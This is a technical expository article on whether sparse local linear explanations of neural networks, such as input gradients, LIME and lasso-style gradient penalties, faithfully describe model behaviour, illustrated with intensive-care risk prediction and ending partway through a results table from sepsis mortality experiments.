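# Faithfulness of Sparse Local Linear Explanations of Neural Network Predictions

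## What is a sparse local linear explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A sparse local linear explanation is a list of coefficients that describes how a prediction model behaves near one case. The model is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of parameters tuned on past data. Suppose a network estimates that an intensive-care patient has a 30% risk of dying in hospital. The list might have coefficients for lactate, age and urine output, each giving the rate at which the predicted risk changes with that input, and zeros for forty other inputs. The explanation is sparse because most of its coefficients are zero or close to zero, linear because the effects of the inputs add up, and local because another patient would get different coefficients.

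Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, count the need for explanations among the key barriers to using AI models in clinics. Some researchers have tried to meet this need by training networks with penalties that keep the explanations short. A short explanation is easier to read than a long one, but it is useful only if it describes what the network does. This property is called faithfulness, and it covers several different things.

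### Coefficients for a model and coefficients for a patient

Many clinical risk scores are logistic regressions, and in a logistic regression the coefficients are the model. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a predicted probability p, and sets them equal to a weighted sum of the D inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_D x_D

Anyone who has the weights and the constant b₀ can reproduce every prediction with a calculator.

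Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Suppose its coefficient is 0.4 in log-odds per standard deviation (the typical spread of lactate values across patients) and the patient's predicted risk is 30%. The log-odds are then log(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. One standard deviation more lactate raises them to −0.45, a risk of about 39%. The same increase takes a patient who starts at 5% only to about 7%. As Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, a logistic regression coefficient is therefore not a direct effect on the predicted risk. To convert it into one, a reader also needs to know the patient's starting risk.

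A neural network has no fixed coefficient for lactate on either scale. It passes the inputs through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. A common function is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit may output zero for one patient, and so pass on nothing about lactate, but be active for another. The effect of extra lactate therefore depends on the lactate level itself and on the patient's other measurements. Forcing the coefficients to be the same for every patient typically reduces such a model to an ordinary linear one, as Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*.

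What a network does have is a set of coefficients at each point. The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly, with all else fixed. In a linear model these rates are the coefficients themselves, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes, and they are the same everywhere. In a network they vary, and near a patient x they give a first-order approximation, a reading that *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) also adopts:

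f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g₁d₁ + … + g_D d_D

Here g₁ to g_D are the entries of the gradient and d₁ to d_D are small changes in the inputs.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the predicted probability to explain a single case. They trained a non-linear classifier to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Epoxides, a group of atoms found in many toxic molecules, generally had positive gradients, so their presence raised the predicted probability. In steroids that contain an epoxide, almost all the gradients were just below zero. A single global coefficient would hide this difference. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides, but the model had not been given this information.

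Baehrens and colleagues worked with probabilities, while the lactate coefficient is in log-odds. Multiplying the log-odds gradient by p(1 − p) converts it to a probability gradient. For a patient with a predicted probability of 30%, this factor is 0.21, so a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 8.4 percentage points per standard deviation. Every input gets the same multiplier, so the ranking of inputs for that patient does not change.

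The other way to get a local list is to fit a linear model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the case, giving nearby copies more weight. A gradient describes an infinitely small neighbourhood, whereas a fitted model averages over one whose width someone must choose. The two lists can therefore disagree about a patient even when both are calculated correctly.

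### Why short lists, and what the lasso does

A linear explanation can still be too long to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. They therefore limit the explanation to a fixed number of inputs.

For logistic regression the usual tool is older. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, describe an L1 penalty on the weights as a common way to learn sparse models, which people find easier to interpret because they depend on fewer inputs. Statisticians call regression with this penalty the lasso. Training then minimises

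prediction error + λ(|b₁| + … + |b_D|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value is what produces exact zeros. Shrinking a coefficient by a small amount saves λ times that amount, however small the coefficient already is. An input whose coefficient reduces the error by less than it costs ends up at zero. A penalty on squared coefficients works differently, because its pull fades as a coefficient approaches zero, and it leaves many small values behind.

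In the simplest case, linear regression with uncorrelated inputs on a common scale and half the mean squared error as the error term, the lasso moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient toward zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, coefficients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as creatinine and urea often do in kidney patients, the lasso may keep one and drop the other. The dropped input may still be strongly linked to the outcome, because a zero coefficient means only that the model does without that input given the others.

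A neural network's weights are different from its local coefficients, so a trainer can put an L1 penalty on either. Ross and colleagues tried both in their 2017 experiments. A penalty during training changes the network, perhaps so that its output responds to fewer inputs. Capping the number of inputs listed in an explanation leaves the network unchanged and omits inputs from the explanation. Both methods can produce equally short lists, so a reader cannot tell from the length which one was used.

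### Three claims a reader may take from the list

A clinician who sees "lactate: 0.4" could draw any of three conclusions about the model. The first is that if lactate rose very slightly from its current value, the predicted log-odds would rise at a rate of 0.4 per standard deviation. The second is that the coefficient also predicts the effect of a realistic change, so that one standard deviation more lactate would raise the prediction from 30% to 39%. The third is that the prediction of 30% depends on lactate, and more so than on inputs with smaller coefficients.

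A raw gradient satisfies the claim about the rate by definition, so there is nothing to test apart from numerical errors. Baehrens and colleagues say that their own method follows the model "precisely by definition". The disputes in this field are about the other two claims.

To predict the effect of a realistic input change from a gradient, one multiplies the two, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) explains. This assumes that the slope stays constant over the change. Scholbeck and colleagues draw a curved prediction function where following the tangent for one unit gives an error almost as large as the true change in the prediction. They recommend replacing derivatives with the forward difference, f(x with input j raised by h) − f(x), which is exact for any model. For the lactate patient, this means raising lactate by one standard deviation and running the network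 again. If the output is 39%, the coefficient was a good guide to the effect of that increase. An output of 31% would make it a misleading guide, even though it correctly gave the slope at the patient's original lactate level.

Forward differences require a step size, and a large step can land where the model has seen no data. Scholbeck and colleagues mention one standard deviation as an informative choice. In one of their simulations, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on inputs between −5 and 5. One-unit steps from points above 4 ended outside that range, and the resulting effects were too irregular to interpret. Similarly, a record with high lactate and everything else unchanged may not resemble any real patient. Even an exact difference doesn't show the shape of the curve between its two end points.

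Dependence is harder still to establish. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) states the usual assumption in testable form: inputs with larger gradients are more relevant to the model's prediction than inputs with smaller ones. This fails even for simple functions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) discusses 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet the output is 1 only because x is high. If a network treated lactate this way, the lactate coefficient would be zero for the sickest patients.

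Even when a function is exactly linear, with no curvature, its gradient can rank the inputs differently from their contributions to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. An investor puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and the final capital is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, since an extra dollar there returns almost ten times as much. But the first investment contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of investing one more dollar, while the contributions measure the effect of the money already invested, compared with having invested nothing.

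Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, a list with one score per input cannot both stay the same wherever the same linear function applies and contain enough information to recover the output. A linear model of D inputs has D slopes and a constant, so D scores are one too few. They illustrate the trade-off with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the case and multiplies it by the change in each input. Their function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The method gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The input that looks more important changes from x₁ to x₂, even though the slopes are 3 and 1 at both points.

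The statement "the prediction depends on lactate" is incomplete unless we specify whether the measured lactate is being compared with an average value, a normal value, or no measurement at all, and a gradient does not include this comparison.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and truth about the patient

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For a list of coefficients, the reasoning process is just the model's behaviour, and each of the three claims above can be right or wrong about it. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst case when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who believes such an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant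 will reoffend.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong, and this can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful explanation of a model trained on it would list the ID number. A doctor would find that absurd, and would therefore notice a fault in the model that its accuracy score had hidden. A method tuned to produce sensible-looking lists might have named a symptom instead.

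Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking intensive-care doctors whether a list of features looks right measures plausibility.

A faithful explanation need not be true of the patient. Baehrens and colleagues stress that a gradient describes only the model, which can itself be wrong about the world. A perfectly faithful coefficient of 0.4 shows how the network responds to the lactate field in the record, but not that lactate harms this patient or that lowering it with a drug would help.

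Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and for which inputs.

### How researchers measure it

Local fidelity is a measure of how closely a linear explanation reproduces the model's outputs near the case. The version that Ribeiro and colleagues use starts from a set of altered copies z of the case x. For each copy one takes the difference between the model's output f(z) and the explanation's output g(z), squares it, and weights it by closeness to x:

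Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with w(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

A low total means high fidelity. The same calculation works for a gradient if the first-order approximation replaces g. It is mainly relevant to the claim about realistic changes, and the result depends on the width σ and on how one generates the copies. Where the model's output is nearly flat, even an explanation whose weights are all zero scores well.

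Removal tests address dependence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmark tasks for explanations of language models, define two of them using the probability that the model gives to its predicted class:

- comprehensiveness = probability on the full input − probability with the top-ranked inputs removed
- sufficiency = probability on the full input − probability with only the top-ranked inputs kept

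Suppose a network gives a patient an 80% risk of death. Replacing the three listed inputs with their average values lowers the risk to 50%, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. Keeping those three and replacing all the others with their averages gives 75%, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful list should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of inputs to avoid relying on one cut-off, and they report the same scores for random rankings for comparison. Fan and colleagues apply the two measures to risk models built on hospital records, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) still reports both alongside a random ranking.

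The benchmark also shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In one task, a network reads articles on clinical trials and infers whether a treatment changed an outcome. Doctors have marked the passages that support the answer. Rankings from the network's attention weights, which determine how much each word counts when the network pools the text, scored 0.506 for agreement with the doctors, while gradient rankings scored 0.016, about the same as random. But gradients scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.046 against −0.002 for attention. Someone judging the explanations by eye would therefore have chosen the attention rankings, even though removing the words they ranked highest made almost no difference to the prediction. The network was poor at the task and the effects are small, so this is more an illustration than strong evidence.

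A known weakness of removal tests is that a record with its main inputs blanked out may resemble nothing in the training data. Shah and colleagues note that one then cannot conclusively attribute the change in a model's performance to the quality of the explanation. Comparing against random removal helps somewhat, since it also produces odd records, but nobody has found a measure free of such assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) describes all current tests of faithfulness as proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models, and calls their validation an open problem.

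## How does penalising gradients differ from penalising weights?

In a linear model the two penalties are almost the same, because the weights are the gradients. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) note in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that in a network with a single linear layer, a squared penalty on the gradients of the outputs is identical to a squared penalty on the weights. With a hidden layer the two penalties differ, because the network uses the same weights for every patient while its input gradients vary between patients.

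### The loss function

Ross and colleagues train their networks to minimise

L(θ) = H(y, ŷ) + λ_θ ‖θ‖₁ + λ_r ‖∇ₓ H(1/K, ŷ)‖₁

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, y for the true class, ŷ for the predicted probabilities of the K classes, ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the inputs, and ‖·‖₁ for a sum of absolute values. H is the cross-entropy, H(y, ŷ) = −Σ y_k log ŷ_k, the usual measure of error for classifiers. The term with λ_θ is the weight penalty and the term with λ_r is the gradient penalty. Each model in the experiments uses at most one of these penalties. Ross and colleagues call the weight penalty "weight decay", a name that now usually means a penalty on squared weights.

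The gradient penalty contains a second cross-entropy, in which a uniform guess replaces the true class:

H(1/K, ŷ) = −(1/K)(log ŷ₁ + … + log ŷ_K)

This is lowest when every class gets the same probability, and it grows as the prediction becomes more certain. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50% prediction and 1.52 for a 95% one. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the network's certainty can change as the inputs change. It does not depend on the patient's actual outcome.

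Penalties on input gradients predate this loss. Varga and colleagues trace them to Drucker and LeCun in 1991, who penalised the squared gradient of the ordinary training loss and called the method double backpropagation. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a version in which experts mark the inputs that should not matter for a given case, and the penalty applies only to the squared gradients with respect to those inputs. The 2017 loss does not use expert marks and, like the lasso, uses absolute values instead of squares.

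Both penalties depend on the units of measurement. A creatinine coefficient per µmol/L is about 88 times smaller than the same coefficient per mg/dL, so an unscaled penalty would barely shrink it. Ross and colleagues standardise the intensive-care measurements first. They also use the ratio of the initial cross-entropy to the initial gradient term to set λ_r, because the raw size of the gradient term depends on the number of inputs and classes and on whether the code sums or averages over them.

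### Which predictions the gradient penalty restrains

With two classes the gradient penalty has a simple form. Let p be the predicted probability of death and s its log-odds, so that

H(½, ŷ) = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

As s increases, log p changes at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) at the rate −p. The rate for H is therefore −½(1 − p) + ½p, which is p − ½. Multiplying by the gradient of s and adding up the absolute values gives

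‖∇ₓ H(½, ŷ)‖₁ = |p − ½| · ‖∇ₓ s‖₁

This is a lasso penalty on the patient's log-odds coefficients, multiplied by the distance of the prediction from 50%. A trainer could instead penalise the gradient of the probability, which makes the multiplier p(1 − p), or the gradient of the log-odds, which makes the multiplier always 1.

| Predicted risk | Multiplier in Ross and colleagues' penalty | Multiplier if the probability gradient is penalised | Multiplier if the log-odds gradient is penalised |
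|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1 |

For the same log-odds coefficients, a patient with a predicted risk of death of 95% adds more than twice as much to the penalty as a patient at 30%. A patient at exactly 50% adds nothing, however many inputs the explanation lists. This is because H(½, ŷ) averages the losses for death and survival, and at 50%, raising the predicted risk lowers the first loss exactly as fast as it raises the second. A penalty on the probability gradient has the opposite pattern: it is largest at 50% and nearly vanishes for confident predictions.

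Under this formula, training can reduce the penalty either by shrinking the coefficients or by moving predictions towards 50%. In preliminary experiments, Ross and colleagues noticed that their gradient-penalised networks made less certain predictions, and they suspected that the penalty was the cause. Moving predictions towards 50% can change the risk that a clinician reads without changing how patients are ranked.

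Ross and colleagues balanced the outcome classes in their intensive-care data, so the average risk was 50%. In unbalanced hospital records, most patients might have a risk near 5%. The multiplier would then be about 0.45 for them and would shrink for patients at intermediate risk, where an explanation may be most useful. Ross and colleagues report that their version performed better than penalties on probabilities or log-odds, but they give no figures.

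### More than two classes, and shifted logits

A classifier with K classes computes a raw score, or logit, z_k for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Varga and colleagues show that the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z_k is ŷ_k − y_k. Putting 1/K in place of y_k gives the penalised vector for any number of classes:

∇ₓ H(1/K, ŷ) = Σ (ŷ_k − 1/K) ∇ₓ z_k

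The multipliers ŷ_k − 1/K sum to zero, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds zero times the gradient of g to the vector, leaving it unchanged. The probabilities also stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The gradients of the individual logits have no such protection. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g to every logit can change these gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction. Suppose a network's logit for death is 0.4 × lactate and its logit for survival is 0. Adding 3 × age − 0.4 × lactate to both turns the death logit into 3 × age. A list of features taken from that logit would now include age and omit lactate, although every patient's predicted risk is unchanged. The log-odds, the difference between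 the two logits, still have a coefficient of 0.4 for lactate and none for age.

A network could therefore easily satisfy a penalty on one class's logit without becoming any simpler, by moving all its dependence on the inputs into the other logit. Ross and colleagues' penalty prevents this. It still does not make gradients unique in every respect, since loss gradients can differ considerably between networks with nearly the same losses, as Srinivas and Fleuret also show.

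### Weights that cancel

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the log-odds are

z(x) = b₀ + Σ aᵢ relu(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ holds the weights from the inputs to unit i, bᵢ is the unit's bias (a constant added to its sum), and aᵢ is its output weight. A unit with a negative sum outputs zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. The coefficient of input j is therefore

g_j = Σ aᵢ wᵢ_j, summed over the active units only

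The two-unit network z = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) has six non-zero weights, but its gradient at (1, 0.5) is (2, 0). Both units are active there, with inputs of 1.5 and 0.5, so the coefficient of x₁ is 1 + 1 = 2 and that of x₂ is 1 − 1 = 0. An explanation that lists only x₁ is accurate while both units stay active, because z then equals 2x₁, but it fails once x₂ exceeds x₁.

This cancellation does not reduce a weight penalty, which pulls both x₂ weights towards zero wherever the patient lies. If they reached zero, the network would become 2 relu(x₁), which gives the same output at (1, 0.5) but 2 instead of 2.5 at (1, 1.5). Removing x₂ from one patient's list this way removes it from everyone's. At (1, 0.5), the x₂ coefficient is already zero, so a gradient penalty there cannot shrink it further. That penalty would be the same with x₂ weights of 1.9 and −1.9, which also cancel and keep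 both units active at that point.

At (1, 1.5) only one unit is active and the gradient is (1, 1). The L1 penalty on the log-odds gradient is 2 there, as it is at (1, 0.5), so it favours neither the short list nor the long one, and the choice between them depends on the prediction error. A squared penalty would be 4 for a gradient of (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so it would favour spreading the same total effect over both inputs.

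The weight penalty can also change when the function does not. Multiplying the hidden weights by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves every prediction and gradient of the two-unit network unchanged, but raises the sum of absolute weights from 6 to 40.2.

There is still a link between the two penalties, and it runs in one direction. Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks*, study the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the absolute values:

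Σᵢ Σ_j |aᵢ wᵢ_j|

They prove, for smooth activation functions, that this sum limits how much the output can change when each input moves by a bounded amount. For ReLU networks the same limit follows from the formula for g_j, because a sum can't exceed the total of its terms' absolute values. In the two-unit network the path norm is 4, while the gradient's L1 norm at (1, 0.5) is 2. Cancellation causes the gap here, and inactive units can cause it at other points. A small path norm therefore guarantees small gradients everywhere, although a network with large weights can also have small gradients.

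### Removing an input everywhere or in one region

Penalising weights removes an input from every patient's list only if training sets all the weights leaving that input to zero. An L1 penalty on individual weights does not specifically encourage zeros to be grouped by input. The intensive-care networks of Ross and colleagues have 47 inputs and 50 units in the first hidden layer, with 2,350 weights between them. If 90% of these weights were zero and the remaining 235 were spread evenly across the inputs, each input would keep five, and all 47 could still appear in a patient's list.

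Ross and colleagues' observations of the first layer of these networks are consistent with this. The weight penalty zeroed many more weights than the gradient penalty did, but it tended to zero all the weights into a hidden unit, whereas the gradient penalty tended to zero all the weights leaving an input. A trainer who wants to drop inputs across all predictions can instead use the group lasso, which keeps or removes all the weights leaving an input as one block. *Flexible, Non-Parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2020) lists several methods that penalise such blocks.

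In some problems, different inputs matter in different regions of the input space. Ross and colleagues built an artificial example with 49 inputs and six regions. In each region, the label is the sign of the product of two inputs, and which two depends on the region. A network that dropped inputs globally would have to keep every input that matters in any region, so the lists of inputs used to explain its predictions could be too long in every region. With the gradient penalty, an average of two inputs per example had sizeable gradients, compared with five with the weight penalty. Ross and colleagues describe the gradient-penalised networks as locally sparse but not globally sparse.

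This flexibility has a drawback, because the gradient penalty acts only at the training examples. A network could in principle be flat at each of them and change steeply in between. Varga and colleagues raise this objection but report that ordinary training did not find such solutions in their experiments. They penalised squared gradients and aimed for accuracy, mostly on images, so the finding may not carry over to sparse lists for patients. Ross describes a related failure in a small two-dimensional problem. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training began to find areas, usually near the edge of the data, where it could set the gradients to zero.

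### Differentiating twice

Ordinary training needs the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. With a gradient penalty, the loss itself contains a derivative, so the software has to differentiate twice:

1. Run the patient's inputs through the network to get the prediction.
2. Work backwards from H(1/K, ŷ) to the inputs to get the gradient, and add up its absolute values.
3. Treat steps 1 and 2 as one long calculation, and work backwards through all of it to find how the penalty changes with each weight.
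4. Add the result to the usual derivative of the prediction error, and adjust the weights.

Drucker and LeCun had to derive these calculations by hand, which limited them to small networks. Varga and colleagues give a full implementation of two such penalties in a few lines of code. Etmann's *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes the long calculation as a network of twice the depth and counts the computationally heavy steps. A network with L layers of weights needs 2L − 1 of these steps for ordinary training and, in the general case, 5L − 2 with a penalty. The intensive-care networks have three layers of weights, so a penalty raises the number from 5 to 13.

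A ReLU unit switches on where wᵢ · x + bᵢ = 0, so its bias helps to decide where the network switches from one set of coefficients to another. But biases do not appear in the formula for g_j. They only affect which units the sum includes. At (1, 1.5) in the two-unit network, the first unit's sum is 2.5. Lowering its bias doesn't change the gradient until the bias reaches −2.5, where the unit switches off and the gradient's L1 norm drops from 2 to 0. Gradient descent can't detect this drop in advance, because it relies on the effects of small changes, and small changes to the bias before that point leave the norm the same.

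Etmann shows that, for penalties on the log-odds gradient, the signal to the biases is exactly zero except at the switching points, where the derivative does not exist. Ross and colleagues' penalty differs slightly because its multiplier |p − ½| depends on p, which depends on the biases. This signal moves predictions towards 50%, but it does not move the bend to where more patients would have short lists. The hidden weights do get a direct signal, and changing them shifts the switching points as a side effect.

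The sudden jumps seem to matter less in practice than expected. Etmann finds that averaging the penalty over a batch of examples smooths them, and shows this with a small network fitted to a sine curve. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems they could attribute to the jumps. Softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is another option. Srinivas and Fleuret use it for a related penalty because its second derivatives are not zero. With softplus, the biases also receive a signal.

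### Why exact zeros are rare

Whether the lasso produces exact zeros depends on how the software minimises the loss. Suppose a weight is 0.0003, the prediction error does not depend on it, and each step of gradient descent moves it by 0.0005 towards zero. The weight then alternates between −0.0002 and 0.0003 and never reaches zero. Allerbo and Jörnsten explain that gradient descent cannot handle the kink in the absolute value at zero, and that the usual workarounds leave no parameter at exactly zero. The user must then choose a threshold below which a weight counts as zero.

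Proximal gradient descent avoids this. It first takes a step on the prediction error alone, then moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. The weight of 0.0003 becomes 0 and stays there. The lasso applies the same shrinkage to coefficients in the simplest linear case. Allerbo and Jörnsten note that proximal gradient descent does not combine with Adam, the optimiser that Ross and colleagues used for their intensive-care networks, so they train with Adam first and switch to proximal steps at the end. Latorre and colleagues derive an efficient proximal step for the path norm.

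A third approach replaces each weight w with a product of two numbers, u × v, and penalises u² + v². For a given w, this sum is smallest when u and v have the same size, where it equals 2|w|. Splitting a weight of 0.09 into 0.3 × 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.18, while splitting it into 0.9 × 0.1 gives 0.82. The squared penalty on the factors therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the weight, but without the kink at zero. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) explains that the resulting problem has the same minima as the L1 version and that ordinary gradient descent can be used on it. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning* (2026) dates the idea to 1998, and *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) extends it to whole blocks of weights.

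A ReLU network already contains such products, since each hidden unit multiplies its input weights by its output weight. Squared weight decay on a one-hidden-layer network therefore works like an L1 penalty on the units, where unit i contributes |aᵢ| times the Euclidean length of wᵢ. It can remove units, but it does not promote sparsity among the input weights within a unit.

None of these methods directly produces exact zeros in an input gradient. The coefficient g_j is a sum over the active units, so a proximal step cannot set it to zero as it could a stored number. The sum is exactly zero only if all its terms are zero or they cancel. Ross and colleagues therefore count an input as relevant for an example when its gradient is at least a tenth of the largest one.

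### Adversarial training as a hidden gradient penalty

Adversarial training also tends to produce sparse gradients, although its loss does not mention them. The trainer replaces each example with a slightly altered copy, chosen to make the network's error as large as possible. In the standard version, each input may change by at most a budget ε. If the network is close to linear over such small changes, the worst alteration moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, and the output changes by

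ε(|g₁| + … + |g_D|)

If a local linear approximation has coefficients of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, altering each input by at most 0.1 can change its output by up to 0.07. Reducing the L1 norm of the gradient protects the network against such alterations and favours sparse gradients. If the limit instead applies to the Euclidean length of the whole alteration, protection requires reducing the gradient's Euclidean length, which does not favour sparsity.

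Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this approximation into a theorem. It covers two-class problems and networks with one hidden ReLU layer, trained to minimise

average loss + ε · V + λ · ½ Σ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖₂²)

For each example of class 0, V takes the largest rise in the output that an alteration within the budget can cause. For each example of class 1 it takes the largest fall. It averages these and divides by ε. The last term is squared weight decay. The theorem lets the number of examples n and the number of hidden units m grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The best networks then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a function f with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all functions that achieve it, f has the smallest value of

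average of ‖∇ₓ f‖₁ over the data + α · C(f)

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and C(f) is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of unlimited width can represent f. For a linear function with weights w, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which is closely related to the lasso penalty. Unlike Ross and colleagues' version, it has no factor that depends on p.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

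- The budget must shrink slowly, so that (log n)^1.5 / (ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) both go to zero. Setting m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) is enough, which gives a budget of 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million.
- Weight decay must stay in proportion to the budget, so that α is neither zero nor infinite.
- The loss must change at a bounded rate, and extreme constant predictions must be clearly worse than the best ones. Cross-entropy qualifies if both classes occur.
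- The inputs must lie in a bounded region, with a continuous density for each class and some data everywhere. Yes-or-no inputs such as sex or ventilation, which are common in hospital records, violate this.
- Some function that such networks can represent at finite cost must achieve the lowest expected loss.

The result concerns the best possible networks, or ones very close to them, which gradient descent may not find. Lunk and colleagues also note that their objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, which do not include cross-entropy.

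In the limit, the gradient term only breaks ties between functions with equally low loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, cross-entropy leaves no ties, because it is strictly convex in the log-odds and so has a single minimiser. The limit is therefore that minimiser, whether or not its gradients are sparse. Absolute-error loss does allow ties, for instance where both classes are equally likely and any output between 0 and 1 is equally good. For a network trained with cross-entropy, any sparsity must come from the penalty's effect at a finite budget and sample size, which the theorem does not describe.

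Experiments suggest that this effect is real. Lunk and colleagues first used a two-dimensional problem with a central square in which both classes are equally likely, so the data do not determine the boundary there. Normal training produced a ragged boundary. Both their objective and standard adversarial training produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where only one input matters. With a Euclidean budget, the boundary ran roughly along the diagonal.

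They then trained networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell photographs of frogs from those of ships. They measured Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all the gradient entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. Sparsity was about 0.12 after normal training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with their own objective. In larger image networks, which the theorem does not cover, sparsity also rose with the budget. Weight decay alone hardly affected it, and training with a Euclidean budget did not increase it. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely close to it.

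These results concern squared weight decay, so they do not show that an L1 weight penalty would fail to shorten the lists. They also appear to conflict with an earlier observation by Ross, who compared L1 and squared gradient penalties on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that the L1 version was not significantly sparser. Ross suggests that sparsity in single pixels may be neither achievable nor desirable for complex images, where a pixel means little by itself. A lactate value is meaningful by itself, so hospital records are a fairer test of the L1 penalty.

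## What did experiments with these penalties on patient data find?

Ross and colleagues tested both penalties on hospital records in the 2017 workshop paper that introduced the gradient penalty. One of their six datasets came from intensive care, and the task was to predict which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would die in hospital.

### Data, networks and penalty strengths

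The records came from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care stays. Each example combined a patient's demographic details with readings from a four-hour slice of the stay, for a total of 47 inputs. One patient can supply many slices, so Ross and colleagues kept all of a test patient's slices out of the training data. They also balanced the classes so that deaths were as common as survivals.

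For this task and three others, they used a ReLU network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. They trained it without a penalty, with the weight penalty and with the gradient penalty. All three versions used dropout, which usually reduces overfitting by randomly switching off some of a layer's units (here a fifth) at each training step.

Ross and colleagues set the strength of the gradient penalty through the ratio of initial cross-entropy to the initial gradient term. The ratio was 3:4 for sepsis, 1:2 for a synthetic task, 1:10 for census data and 1:100 for text. If the first number in each ratio refers to cross-entropy, the gradient term started out a third larger than cross-entropy for sepsis and 100 times as large for text. They report one strength per dataset and do not explain how they chose it.

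Their measure of list length, the effective number of features, is the average number of inputs per example that pass the one-tenth threshold. Each table cell gives the test AUC, followed by the effective number of features.

| Model | Sepsis deaths (47 inputs) | Synthetic task (49 inputs) | Income from census data (89 inputs) | Newsgroup text (5,000 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.809 / 29 | 0.498 / 32 | 0.904 / 13 | 0.891 / 1,789 |
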